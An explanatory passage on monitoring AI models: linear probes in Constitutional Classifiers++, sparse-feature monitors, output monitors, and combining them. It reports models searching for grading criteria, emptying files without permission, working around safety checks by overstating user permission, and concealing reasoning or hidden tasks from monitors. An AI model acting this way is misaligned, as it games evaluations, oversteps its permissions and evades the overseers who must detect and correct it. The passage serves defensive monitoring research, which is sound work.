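Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separate language models to check conversations for help with dangerous weapons. These models added 23.7 percent to the cost of running Claude and made it refuse an extra 0.38 percent of real conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) cut this cost with a linear probe that reuses activations Claude already computes. A probe that reads every layer of a model with 46 layers of width 4,096 takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

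The probe reads all layers at once and updates its score as Claude writes. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token would not trigger an alarm. On about 7,000 attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, the version that read every layer let about 1.4 percent succeed, and versions that read fewer layers let more succeed.

In the full system, the probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The final score combines the outputs of both. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on 5.5 percent of conversations and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. The system needed 3.5 percent of the computation of the earlier classifiers. Human testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system.

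The second step, in which another classifier checks the conversations the probe flags, is essential because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and the probe flags 90 of them along with 5.5 percent of the rest. Refusing every flagged conversation would be unacceptable, because it would block about 55,000 harmless conversations to stop 90 harmful ones.

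Both companies' systems look for misuse by people, and developers can provide thousands of realistic examples of this. Developers have far fewer examples of a capable model deceiving people on its own initiative, so the systems' low error rates may not apply to detecting that kind of deception.

### Monitoring sparse features

A sparse autoencoder converts the residual stream into a longer list of numbers, called features, and a sparse-feature monitor tracks some of them. Training the autoencoder doesn't require labeled examples, but someone has to choose which features to track. If the autoencoder divides deception into separate features for false claims, omissions and hidden plans, a monitor that tracks only the first will miss the other two.

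Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the use of such a monitor during training. Anthropic trained an autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and then:

1. used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested;
2. sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation;
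3. flagged a transcript if that activation was in the top 1 percent relative to a reference set;
4. had Claude group the flagged transcripts and remove those in which, for example, the model was only reading about deception;
5. reviewed the most worrying groups by hand.

The filtering is needed because flags add up across features. If 50 independent features each flagged 1 percent of ordinary transcripts, about 39 percent of those transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would have at least one flag.

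The monitor found real problems. In one case, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a file system for the criteria it would be scored on. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. These examples don't show how much misbehaviour the method misses.

Anthropic also found that features linked to breaking rules made destructive actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, apparently because they sometimes made the model more cautious. An active feature is therefore a reason to read the transcript, but on its own it is weak evidence of what the model will do.

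Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor revealed, but never used the features as a direct training signal. Optimization pressure can make internal monitors less reliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines this risk for probes.

### Monitoring outputs and written reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's answers, actions or written reasoning doesn't need any function to be localized. If a model deletes a database without permission, the command is visible whether five attention heads or five thousand contributed to it. But this kind of monitor can't detect a plan before the model writes about it or acts on it, and some lies can't be recognized from the text alone.

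Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found cases in which the model worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. These and a few related cases occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. Anthropic saw no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception.

The same model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden tasks without detection. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The company also analysed the model's internals to check how far it could trust its own assessment of the model's behaviour. This is a sensible use of internal monitors when the visible evidence may be incomplete.

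### Making internal monitors more reliable

Reading several layers helps when the information is easier to read in some layers than in others, as Cunningham and colleagues found. Combining different monitors can cover more routes. In the example with routes A and B, suppose a second monitor catches 60 percent of cases on B and none on A. Together, the two monitors catch 88 percent of all cases (76 + 12) when B has a fifth of them, and 77.5 percent (47.5 + 30) when B has half. If each monitor flags 1 percent of harmless cases and their mistakes are independent, together they flag almost 2 percent.

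The gain from combining monitors depends on them making different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. They chose the weight for each combination using the test data, which favours the combinations somewhat, but equal weights worked almost as well for the best combination.

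After every model update, developers need to retest the monitor on fresh examples and reset its threshold. An unchanged AUROC is not enough, as Tsatsos's results show. Retraining a small probe is easy once labelled examples exist, since Tsatsos needed only 450 prompts. Collecting examples of new kinds of misbehaviour is harder, and the old examples may all involve a route that the updated model rarely uses.

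When a monitor reads particular units, a developer can find some of the routes that the monitor misses by ablating all of those units together and checking whether the behaviour survives. If it does, other units can produce the behaviour, and the monitor should cover them too. The test may reveal a backup that the intact model never uses, but even a backup shows where further training could move the function.

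Chen and colleagues combine two kinds of patching to find units that can substitute for each other. When either of two units is enough to produce an output, ablating them one at a time misses both. If both are turned off first, switching either one back on restores the output, which reveals the redundancy. This works for a known pair, but a large model has far too many possible combinations to test them all.

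### Which monitors to rely on as models grow

Monitoring chosen heads or neurons seems to be the least reliable way to detect problems in larger models, because the results on refusal and sycophancy suggest that any small group of heads matters less in those models. Chen and colleagues add that circuit discovery is hard in very large models. Monitoring particular units is still useful for investigating how a model produced a known behaviour, especially if ablating those units together supports the explanation.

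Of the internal methods, probes have the best evidence behind them. In Tsatsos's experiments, the 32-billion-parameter model had the highest AUROC on both sets of prompts, although the smaller models did not follow a consistent order. Probes also work on Gemini and Claude, at a scale where circuit analysis is rare. A probe is a good first filter for harms that developers can illustrate with many varied examples, provided that a slower monitor checks its alarms and someone retests it after each update. When the concern is deception that a model undertakes on its own, the absence of an alarm is better treated as weak evidence of honesty.

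Sparse features are better suited to finding transcripts worth reading than to being the only means of detecting problems. Anthropic has used them on one of its most capable models, so they can be applied to large models. But a larger model may represent more concepts, and an autoencoder that does not grow with it could omit or merge more of them.

Spreading a function over more units should not by itself make output monitors less effective. They may become less effective if models get better at controlling what they reveal, and the results for Mythos 5.1 give some reason to expect that. An operator of a very capable model therefore has good reason to run probes alongside output monitors, since a probe can sometimes detect a property that the model never states.
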